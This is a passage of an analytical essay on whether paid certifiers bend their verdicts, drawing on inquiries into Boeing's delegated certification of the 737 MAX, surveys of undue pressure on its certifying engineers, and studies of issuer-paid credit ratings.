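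The second instance concerns a November 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four unit members knew about the test, and Boeing included the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House staff found no evidence that anyone shared the finding with the FAA.

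Boeing said it had no obligation to share the document, and the House staff accept that no rule required the company to disclose the finding. The lack of a rule allowed the four members to stay silent but doesn't explain why they did. They may have dismissed one slow response as an outlier because the accepted figure was so much lower, or they may have thought disclosure was up to the company. Because all four stayed silent, a shared understanding of the job seems a likelier explanation than individual timidity, although people who work for the same managers can also learn the same deference.

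In the third instance, unit members raised the right questions, but only inside Boeing. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's adjustments, a member raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the member did not tell the FAA. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

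Here the main failure was the colleagues' mistaken judgement. The member may have been persuaded by the test pilots' answer, which would also be an honest mistake, or may have stopped out of deference to the company's experts. Boeing's procedures also made it harder to take the concern further. The multinational panel found that unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office only on technical matters, to understand an FAA-documented method of showing compliance, and that this prevented them from communicating freely about concerns. A worry that colleagues had already dismissed fell outside those limits. A designee under the earlier system could have mentioned it to an FAA counterpart in an ordinary conversation.

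The fourth instance came after the FAA certified the aircraft. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. A unit member agreed to Boeing's plan to postpone the fix until 2020 and did not inform the FAA. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash.

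FAA safety regulations did not require such an alert, but the design the FAA had approved included one, so every MAX Boeing built had to have a working alert. The acting head of the FAA confirmed this in 2019. The absence of a disclosure rule is therefore a poor excuse for not telling the FAA. A member might honestly have considered the alert unimportant, but could then have informed the FAA and recommended a delay. Deference to Boeing's schedule is the most likely explanation for the failure to do so, but that failure came five months after the FAA approved the design and cannot explain the approval.

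None of these accounts shows a member of Boeing's unit signing a finding they believed was false. A rating agency both holds the evidence and gives the verdict, so investigators can compare the two. Boeing held much of the evidence about MCAS, but responsibility for the verdict was divided between its unit and the FAA. The FAA could therefore approve something that Boeing's evidence did not support, without anyone knowingly writing anything untrue.

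Four instances are also few for a five-year project with about 1,500 unit members. As with the rating agencies' emails, investigators were looking for failures, so the list is weak evidence of how often members kept quiet. The instances matter mainly because two of them concerned the features of MCAS that brought down both aircraft.

### FAA managers who overruled their specialists

FAA managers, as well as certifiers employed by Boeing, gave way to the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes disputes over the rudder cables on the MAX and the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. FAA specialists judged that the designs were potentially unsafe and did not comply with the regulations, but their managers overruled them. The committee's staff conclude that the managers acted to support Boeing's business interests.

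These managers drew federal salaries, and Boeing could not appraise or dismiss them, so being paid by Boeing cannot fully explain lenient approvals. Neither dispute involved MCAS. The managers may have been right, since specialists can be too cautious and somebody has to settle disagreements. But the House staff say some of the decisions appear to have broken FAA regulations or guidance, which would be harder to defend as a difference of technical opinion.

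The MITRE Corporation surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and the results suggest that the complaint was widespread. Nearly half of respondents disagreed that the FAA bases safety decisions on data regardless of external pressure, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry. Yet 71% believed that their immediate manager supported safety, so staff mainly distrusted people higher up. Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees replied, and those with grievances may have been more willing to.

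FAA managers had other reasons to accommodate Boeing. In 2012 and again in 2018, Congress told the agency to expand delegation. In 2017 the FAA reorganised its certification service, partly to make approvals faster and their timing more predictable. The reorganisation drew on the work of a 2012 advisory committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee. An official in this position could come to think that helping the manufacturer stay on schedule was part of the job. The House staff call the result "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees.

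The FAA was also lenient after the first crash, when the decision was entirely its own. In December 2018 its staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash followed in March. Because the estimate covered the fleet's whole lifetime, an official who expected a quick correction could have thought the risk in the meantime was small. Still, publicly paid officials accepted that risk even though their own agency had produced an alarming estimate. A year after the estimate, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House staff that he was not familiar with its details.

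### The case for honest error

The best argument for honest error is that hardly anyone knew all the facts. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not give certification documents to the FAA about the changes that made MCAS more powerful. Some FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News. Within hours of approving the more powerful version in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

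Even Boeing's managers seem to have been poorly informed. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign but told House staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Teal had good reason to plead ignorance after two crashes. But if he was telling the truth, no one person both knew the weaknesses of MCAS and was responsible for the decision.

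The multinational panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known all the details. If so, the FAA engineers made an honest error based on incomplete evidence. This does not clear Boeing, which had the missing evidence. The FAA may also have made too little effort, because the House staff found that it had not asked enough questions.

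The other part of the argument concerns pilots. In a system safety assessment, engineers list what could go wrong and rate how serious each failure would be. They then calculate the probability of a bad outcome, considering how each component could fail and how the crew would respond. Boeing and the FAA decided that a malfunctioning MCAS would look to pilots like a "runaway stabilizer", in which the tail surface moves when it shouldn't. Pilots already trained to handle that emergency by cutting electrical power to the system moving the tail. The assessment rated an MCAS failure as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer.

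A small example, with invented figures, shows how much depends on the pilots. Suppose a false sensor reading triggers MCAS once in a million flights. If one crew in 10,000 fails to respond correctly, the aircraft crashes once in

1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion flights.

If one crew in ten fails, the plane crashes once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often. The engineers could be right about the sensor and still get the risk badly wrong, much as a rating analyst could be right about each mortgage but wrong about how likely they were to default together.

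The assumption that pilots would respond quickly also affected how closely anyone examined it. The Special Committee explains that engineers assess a failure more thoroughly when they expect it to be more severe. If they trust pilots to deal with a failure quickly, they rate it as less severe and analyse it less thoroughly, so they are less likely to find out that pilots can't deal with it. FAA rules did not require tests that combined mechanical failures with human ones. Boeing considered a slow response potentially catastrophic if one angle-of-attack sensor was lost and the other then gave false readings, but it did not analyse that situation because it judged it extremely improbable.

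The industry normally assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and the four-second figure came from FAA guidance. An independent certifier who followed the same guidance could have made the same mistake, whoever paid. The Special Committee concluded, with hindsight, that several assumptions about pilots' performance and training may no longer hold for airlines around the world. Three crews faced faulty readings that triggered MCAS, and two of them lost control. The other crew was flying the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia the next day, and recovered only after a pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them what to do.

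The honest-error account has some weaknesses. Unlike most forecasters of house prices before 2007, Boeing had a test result that contradicted the assumption. It also failed to repeat its analyses of single and multiple failures after making MCAS more powerful in 2016. That was at best low effort, since the change could make the same sensor failure much more dangerous.

Boeing may also have tried to protect the assumption after the crashes. A staff investigation for the Senate Commerce Committee, prompted by whistleblowers in April 2019, found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests before letting the MAX fly again. By then Boeing and the FAA knew that reaction times mattered, so an innocent misunderstanding is less plausible than it was in 2016. The finding also suggests that a company can influence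 a test even when the regulator runs it instead of the company's own unit.

### How far the inquiries disagree

The Special Committee gave the most favourable account. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and made "good faith compliance efforts", and that delegation was appropriate and effective. It rejected the criticism that delegation amounts to "self-certification", citing the duty of the delegated unit's members to act independently, the company's duty to protect them from interference, and the FAA's oversight.

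However, the committee described its work as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its mandate was not to find fault. The Secretary of Transportation had told it to review the process, not to evaluate the aircraft or the assumptions behind it. Its report is therefore good evidence about whether people followed the procedures, but poor evidence about why a particular unit member stayed silent. Much of its case for independence describes what the rules require. The committee acknowledged that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety, and it recommended that the FAA and industry address concerns about undue pressure.

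The multinational panel was more critical. It found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members and recommended that the FAA check whether they could work without it and speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. But it did not tie the pressure to any decision about MCAS. Its evidence on MCAS was mainly about missing information and too little FAA involvement, which could have caused the same failure even if the unit's members had felt no pressure.

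The Department of Transportation OIG agreed with the Special Committee that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were adequately independent. These findings are compatible because people can follow a process that gives them too little independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations.

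The House staff went furthest, concluding that the arrangement creates "inherent conflicts of interest" that had jeopardised safety. Politics may have influenced how the committee's two parties presented the evidence. When the inspector general published the 2020 timeline, the leading Republicans on the full committee and its aviation subcommittee said it showed that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020). The Democratic staff argued that the certification rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. Their case did not depend on the FAA having broken those rules.

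This shows a limit of Mandel's test, which judges a certifier by whether it followed its published methods. The MAX's approval largely passed that test, but following a published method offers little protection if the method lets the company being examined decide what to tell the examiner.

The House staff trace the conflict of interest to unit members receiving their salary, benefits and supervision from the company. Boeing also paid the earlier designees, so the silence about the simulator test and the dismissed warnings of 2016 are better evidence against company supervision and restricted contact with the FAA than against company pay.

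## What Boeing employees who certify for the FAA report

The inquiries into the 737 MAX found that some members of Boeing's ODA unit knew of problems and did not tell the FAA, but could not establish why. Undue pressure from company staff is one possible reason. Boeing and the FAA have asked unit members about such pressure several times since 2016, and many said they had felt it. It is harder to tell whether the pressure changed their findings. In the two cases where the FAA reported the outcome, the members did not give in.

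### Boeing's surveys of 2016 and 2019

Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. More than 520 members, about a third of the unit, took part. Of these, 39% said they had faced undue pressure, most of them in more than one situation, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

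The committee's staff write in one chapter that the 39% "perceived potential" undue pressure, and in another that they believed they had experienced it. The first claim is weaker, and the respondents' comments suggest that many understood pressure broadly. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules, and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts. A deadline can be too short even if no one means to influence the result, and the likely harm is then low effort rather than bending.

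The people who replied may not have been typical, since members with a grievance had more reason to answer and members who feared reprisals had less. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, so around 14% of the unit's 1,500 members had felt pressure even if nobody else had.

Boeing's leaders played down the survey. When Congress asked then chief executive Dennis Muilenburg about it in October 2019, he stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That figure is reassuring only if they also trusted the reporting process, and 29% feared the consequences of using it. The chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that Boeing regularly trained managers on how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told House staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant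 issue.

When Boeing ran another survey in 2019, 44% of the engineers reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. The first MAX crash had already happened, so the engineers may have been quicker to recognise pressure or more willing to report it. Still, the figures don't suggest that Boeing's training had reduced the problem.

### Inspectors in South Carolina who held firm

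In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two fines, totalling $1.25 million, over Boeing's treatment of unit members at its South Carolina plant. The larger fine, for $1,066,655, concerned allegations that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers who did not hold approved positions in the programme from November 2017 to July 2019. The FAA also alleged that managers from outside the programme had pressured unit members or interfered with their work between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller fine, for $184,522, concerned the inspection of a single 787-9 on 26 February 2020. Boeing settled the allegations in February 2021 for about $1.2 million, Stars and Stripes reported.

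In both cases the FAA found that the members had still made sure the aircraft matched the approved design and were safe to operate before issuing the certificates. This is good evidence that a certifier can give an honest verdict despite pressure from an employer, so the 39% and the 44% don't measure how many members approved something they shouldn't have.

This evidence is a weaker guide to how often members resist pressure. The FAA is more likely to hear about pressure when someone resists it, since a member who quietly signs has little reason to complain. These members were also inspecting finished aeroplanes, which they could compare with an approved design. A member who must judge whether pilots will react to a fault within four seconds has less evidence to cite when a manager disagrees.

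### What unit members told the FAA in 2021

Between May and July 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing staff about the unit's independence. Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, sent the company the results in a letter that August. He wrote that 35% of those interviewed had voiced concerns or shared experiences indicating that "the environment does not support independence of the ODA unit" (quoted in George Herald, 2021).

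That is about 11 of the 32 people. If the FAA had picked them at random from the unit's 1,400 members, the true share could plausibly have been from 20% to 52%. The 35% also includes people with general worries about the unit's structure, so it does not mean that pressure had fallen since Boeing's 2019 survey.

The interviews show more clearly how the pressure worked. One employee described a culture in which unit members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp", and another knew that raising issues was "not appreciated". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) quotes a third unit member, whom Boeing's safety and airworthiness organisation would call into meetings. There, an expert from the aircraft programme would tell the member that their position was flawed and that they could make the finding without involving the FAA. "This is something I have to stand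 up to often," the member said.

This kind of pressure takes the form of a technical argument. Sometimes the expert will be right, and a member who gives way may really have been persuaded. The suggestion to leave out the FAA is harder to defend, because someone confident in the argument would have little reason to avoid a second opinion. In 2016, colleagues at Boeing similarly played down a member's concerns about MCAS, and those concerns never reached the FAA.

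Won concluded that Boeing's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" and proposed an anonymous survey of the whole unit. Boeing supported the survey. It also said it had referred the findings for internal review and reminded managers to respect the unit's independence.

### A certifier at GE threatened with dismissal

The Senate whistleblower report, by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on seven people from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE Aviation, all of whom agreed to be named. Its most detailed account of pressure on a certifier comes from Richard Kucera, who led a division of GE's own ODA. He found 20 to 30 discrepancies in the GE9X, an engine for Boeing's 777X, which GE had to resolve before it could add the engine to its production approval. Kucera says GE threatened to dismiss him for endangering the schedule.

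GE also put Kucera on a "coaching plan", which warned of measures "up to and including termination" if his performance did not improve. The supervisor responsible for the plan was also the lead administrator of GE's ODA. A separate unit gives certifiers little protection if its head also manages them for the company.

Kucera said GE wanted him to lead the plan for getting another engine, the Catalyst, through conformity inspections that he already oversaw for the FAA. GE would therefore have judged him on whether the engine passed while he was responsible for deciding whether it did. Certifiers in that position have a reason to view the engine favourably even if nobody threatens them. Kucera also said that the only unit member handling such inspections at GE's Prague site was too busy with ordinary company work to do them properly.

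This is mainly one engineer's side of a dispute, and GE may have had fair complaints about his work. But he gave the committee the coaching plan, so his memory is not the only evidence of the warning about his job.

Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, described similar treatment. His job was to make sure that suppliers to the 787 followed the rules, not to certify aircraft for the FAA. He said Boeing removed him from assignments whenever compliance clashed with the delivery schedule, and gave him poor performance reviews. He had reason to resent the company, but the FAA substantiated a complaint he made in 2014 about a supplier.

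### Signs of improvement in 2022

In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of its ODA away from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral third party to whom unit members could take concerns. When Boeing surveyed its certifying engineers again that year, 49% said management interference had eased, 45% said it had not changed and 6% said it had worsened.

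But the survey measured whether pressure had changed, not how much remained. An engineer who had never felt pressure and one who still felt as much as before could both truthfully answer that nothing had changed, so the 45% can't be compared with the 44% who reported undue pressure in 2019. The FAA did not consider the problem solved either. When it renewed Boeing's authorization that year, it wanted Boeing to ensure that nobody pressured unit members, even if their concerns threatened schedules or budgets, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

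Even a clear fall in reported pressure would be ambiguous. The share of members who report it is roughly

share who disagree with a manager × share of those whom the manager pressures × share of those who say so in the survey.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of members disagree with a manager at some point, managers pressure 80% of those who disagree, and 80% of those pressured report it. Then about 38% of all members (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8) report pressure. That figure would drop to 19% if managers pressured half as many people, which would be a real improvement. It would drop just as far if fear of reprisals halved the share who reported pressure, or if Boeing appointed half as many people who disagree with managers. In the last case, the survey results would improve even though the unit had become less independent.

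Surveys also miss any bias that the respondents don't notice. The unit member who agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system may have felt no pressure. Someone who has worked alongside Boeing's engineers for years, and admires them, could come to share their view of what the FAA needs to know. That person would honestly tell a survey that they had faced no undue pressure.

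### How pay and careers carried pressure in 2024

Congress ordered an independent review in 2020, and a panel of experts delivered it in February 2024. The review, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, draws on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour, as well as seven surveys by Boeing and two unions and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still punish a unit member through salary, career prospects and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first when the company cuts back.

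Part of the trouble was that Boeing had put little of the new structure into practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed also still described the old organisation. Every year Boeing audited the work each engineer did for the FAA, and the audit involved the engineer's company supervisor, who also had authority over the engineer's pay and career. A supervisor who wanted an approval to go through might therefore mark down an engineer who had held it up.

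This helps explain why designees under the older system could seem independent even though Boeing paid them too. A fixed salary gives an engineer no particular reason to approve or reject a design, but the engineer has a reason to approve it if someone who wants the approval also influences their next pay rise. That person doesn't need to threaten anything, and the engineer would struggle to prove retaliation, because a manager can usually find another explanation for a small rise or an unwelcome assignment.

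Some members told the panel that managers had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked. The panel does not say how many. It also heard that heated but ordinary arguments about compliance sometimes came across as interference, which made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members. Some reports of pressure may therefore describe honest technical disagreements.

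Other findings suggest that employees reported too little. Many distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, and preferred to tell their managers. But the manager who investigated an employee's report could also be the one who set that employee's pay. Employees may also have been cautious in the panel's interviews, because Boeing arranged them and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The briefing may have been routine, but it would still remind employees that the company was paying attention.

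FAA staff also described cases in which a unit member held firm but Boeing reached an agreement with FAA managers that overruled both the member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. The number of refusals therefore does not show how many unsafe or non-compliant products a unit stopped.

Boeing told Fortune (2024) that it had taken "important steps" to build a culture in which employees could speak up. But when the panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect the unit were working, it provided none. The panel therefore based its conclusion that opportunities for retaliation had decreased on the organisation's design and what people said in interviews, and nobody knows how large the improvement was. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of senior managers' annual incentive award for 2022.

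### Schedule pressure in the factories

In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff. Only 47% responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant" and gave the results to the FAA along with its plan for improving safety.

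Some of the 53% may have given a neutral answer rather than saying that their teams had lowered their standards. The negative wording may also have confused people, since an employee who had seen no problem had to agree that pressure did *not* lower standards. But the staff answered while the FAA was limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, compared with up to 52 in 2018, and schedule pressure had persisted even at the slower rate.

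The survey covered the people who build aircraft and their managers, not specifically the unit members who certify the aircraft, so it did not directly measure the certifiers' independence. It is still relevant to certifiers because hurried work produces more faults, and each fault found shortly before delivery is another occasion for someone to ask a unit member to let it pass.

### Pressure to approve a 737 MAX

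The FAA (2025) described such a case in September 2025, when it proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A member of the ODA unit had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and a Boeing employee from outside the ODA pressured the member to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

The FAA did not say whether the member signed. If the member did, this would be the clearest known example of a Boeing certifier giving in to pressure, because the approval would have contradicted the member's own finding. If the member refused, the pressure failed, as it had in South Carolina. In 2020 the FAA said that the South Carolina members had fulfilled their responsibilities. It gave no such assurance this time, but that is not evidence that the member gave in. The FAA was also issuing the MAX's airworthiness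 certificates itself in that period, so a wrongly signed document would not have been enough to put the aircraft into service.

The same announcement covers hundreds of quality-rule violations and two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing presented to the FAA for certificates. The FAA did not link either aircraft to the member who was pressured, or say how much of the fine was for that pressure. Boeing said it was reviewing the penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

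The incident happened at least two years after the reorganisation began, and the pressure came from outside the unit, as it had in South Carolina. Moving the unit's administration away from the business did not stop people in the business from asking a member to approve an aircraft.

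## What happened when the payer or the examiner changed

If certifiers favor whoever pays them, their verdicts should change when the payer does. Most comparisons of fees and ratings cannot test this, because issuers paid throughout. Four episodes come closer: S&P began charging issuers in 1974, Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, researchers in India changed how pollution auditors were hired and paid in 2009, and Boeing and the FAA began taking turns certifying aircraft in 2025. In the first three, verdicts changed with the certifier's incentives. But only S&P's switch was mainly a change of payer, and economists disagree about whether it made ratings worse.

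### S&P begins to charge issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In the four years between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, and the two agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed.

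Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out many other explanations. If companies had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. The SEC's 1975 rule on brokers' capital made high ratings more valuable, but it applied to both agencies. But S&P chose when to switch, and it may have changed its staff or methods around the same time.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as issuers with lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have produced this pattern.

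Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a more favourable explanation. An issuer with a contract has more reason to share private information with the agency, so its rating may be higher because the agency knows more. Bonsall found that companies rated more optimistically by issuer-paid agencies than by investor-paid ones went on to make higher profits. After agencies switched to charging issuers, their predictions of default also became better and earlier relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

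### How ratings can become both more accurate and too generous

If S&P's ratings before 1974 were about right on average, private information should have raised some and lowered others by similar amounts. It can explain the increase only if S&P had been too harsh, at least on some bonds. This is possible, because an agency that knows little about a weak company may rate it low to be safe, and would stop doing so once the company shared more information. That would explain why ratings rose for riskier bonds. It explains the link with fees less naturally, unless S&P did more work when it earned more.

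Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Suppose an agency gives each of 100 bonds a high or low rating, and 10 of the bonds will default. The table shows invented results for an investor-paid agency, an honest issuer-paid agency with better information, and an issuer-paid agency that has the same better information but inflates some ratings.

| | Investor-paid | Issuer-paid, honest | Issuer-paid, bending |
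|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds with a high rating | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Defaults among them | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bonds with a low rating | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Defaults among them | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The agency that bends its ratings gives high ratings to five bonds despite its own evidence that they are weak, and two of them default. Its ratings are higher than the investor-paid agency's but still more accurate. Only 4.7% of its highly rated bonds default, compared with 8.3% of the investor-paid agency's. It also gives low ratings to six of the ten bonds that default, while the investor-paid agency gives low ratings to five.

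Neither the greater accuracy of S&P's ratings nor their higher level shows whether S&P favored the issuers who paid it. Moody's was also paid by issuers, so matching its ratings doesn't prove that S&P's were too high. Finding out would require comparing S&P's ratings with the evidence in its files, as Griffin and Tang later did for CDOs. The link with fees makes some favoritism likely, but investors may still have been better off with slightly inflated ratings from a well-informed agency than with unbiased ratings from a poorly informed one.

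### Moody's becomes a listed company

Dun & Bradstreet, a listed company, owned Moody's from 1962 until October 2000, when it spun Moody's off as a separate listed company. Issuers paid for ratings before and after the spin-off, so a change in who paid cannot explain any change in the ratings.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds with S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. On 5,722 bonds issued from 1995 to 1999, Moody's was on average 0.302 notches stricter than S&P. On 2,783 bonds issued from 2001 to 2005, it was 0.286 notches more lenient. The total change was

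0.302 + 0.286 = 0.588 notches,

which was worth about 0.13 percentage points of yield to an issuer. S&P's own ratings showed no sign of having changed, so the gap moved because Moody's loosened. If Moody's had merely been correcting an unusually strict policy, one would expect it to have stopped near S&P's level, as S&P had stopped at Moody's level in the 1970s. Instead it went about as far past S&P as it had been behind.

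A listing could have this effect by changing managers' rewards. When Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, the value of its managers' shares depended on all of the parent company's businesses, but after the listing it depended on Moody's alone. Revenue is visible every quarter, while the quality of a rating may take years to become clear, so stronger rewards for performance can draw attention away from accuracy. Eric Kolchinsky, the former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had become "one which values revenues at all costs". Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the commission that he had seen no particular difference in culture.

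The pattern across clients supports Kolchinsky. Moody's loosened its ratings more for large issuers, for companies that also issued many structured products, and in industries where Fitch competed hardest. It also loosened them in industries where competition from Fitch had barely changed, so Fitch's expansion cannot be the whole explanation. The loosening still appeared when Kedia and colleagues compared only 1999 with 2001, and when they used Fitch instead of S&P as the benchmark.

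Bonsall's defence is weaker here, because a rating agency's stock-market listing gives its analysts no new access to private information about the companies they rate. Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that the higher ratings predicted default any better. However, their test of actual defaults had little chance of detecting a difference, because by their estimate a rating 0.588 notches higher normally goes with a default rate only about 0.1 percentage points lower, or about three of the 2,783 bonds. They also estimated each company's default risk from market data, which does not require waiting for rare failures, and Moody's ratings did no better on that measure.

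The published version of the study reports that Moody's also became more lenient than S&P on structured products (Kedia and colleagues, 2014). But this was one event at one company, and something else that affected Moody's more than S&P may have changed around 2000. The comparison also doesn't test whether S&P's standards were sound, but it does show that an issuer-paid agency's leniency can change by more than half a notch while issuers keep paying.

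Owners may have influenced particular ratings too. From 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017) found in *Large shareholders and credit ratings* that Moody's rated bonds of companies important to these two investors more favourably than S&P or Fitch did. Moody's and its shareholders may have admired the same qualities in a company. If Moody's instead favoured these companies because of who owned it, changing who paid for ratings would not have removed the bias.

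### S&P's ratings after the new deals stopped

S&P's incentive to please subprime issuers largely disappeared in 2007, so the next two years offer another useful comparison. Issuers sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that S&P could no longer win fees by keeping old ratings high, and had a strong reason to restore its reputation by making them accurate.

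Its ratings stayed too high anyway. In July 2008 analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P had already downgraded many of them, but it still rated 39 of them investment grade. In April it had rated 24 bonds AAA that UBS expected to lose at least some of their principal. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. (He co-wrote some of UBS's forecasts from this period, so he is judging S&P partly against his own team.)

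S&P still had some commercial reasons to hold back on downgrades, though he says it had none. The banks that had arranged subprime deals could still bring it other business, and a sudden mass downgrade would have been an expensive admission of error when investors were angry. But fees from new subprime deals had been the main temptation, and the ratings did not become accurate when those fees went away.

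The remaining errors may still come from issuer-pays, which Lucas himself blames for the lack of skill. He argues that regulators' use of ratings guaranteed demand and issuers wanted high ratings, so for decades S&P could make money without being good at credit analysis. If he is right, the way an agency is paid can damage its work long after issuers stop paying, because a new payer would at first be buying ratings from the same poorly skilled analysts.

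### What investors want from a rating

Investor-paid agencies also have clients to please. Regardless of how risky a security is, investors who own it (a "long" position) would like a high rating because they gain if its price rises, while those with a "short" position would like a low one because they gain if it falls.

In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether a client's position in a company affects how analysts rate it. They had graduate business students act as rating analysts and gave them a rating model's output for two companies, one safer and one riskier. Some students were told that an important client of the agency was long in the companies, and others that it was short. Students rated both companies higher when the client was long. The bias was smaller when the companies' other investors were sophisticated, presumably because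 the students expected closer scrutiny.

This is one of the few experiments in which researchers varied the paying client's interest and kept the evidence the same, so it is good evidence that the interest itself can bias a judgement. It is weaker evidence about real rating agencies, because students have no career in ratings to protect, no committee reviews their work, and an experiment can make one client's wishes more prominent than they would be in an office.

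In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, for false statements in its application for official recognition. The agency had said it did not know whether its subscribers were long or short in particular securities, but the SEC found that staff sometimes did know, and that at least three times someone had passed the information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The sanction does not show that Egan changed a rating.

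When investors pay for ratings, the bias can push ratings up or down. An agency with thousands of small subscribers would struggle to please them all, since some profit when a bond's price rises and others when it falls, but an agency that depends on a single large fund could easily favor that fund's positions. Nearly all issuers want higher ratings, so the bias does not cancel out when issuers pay.

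Issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings are hard to compare because an investor-paid rating is not a neutral benchmark. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That pattern is easier to attribute to the issuer-paid agency, since an investor-paid agency has no obvious reason to be harsher on a competitor's best clients.

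### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

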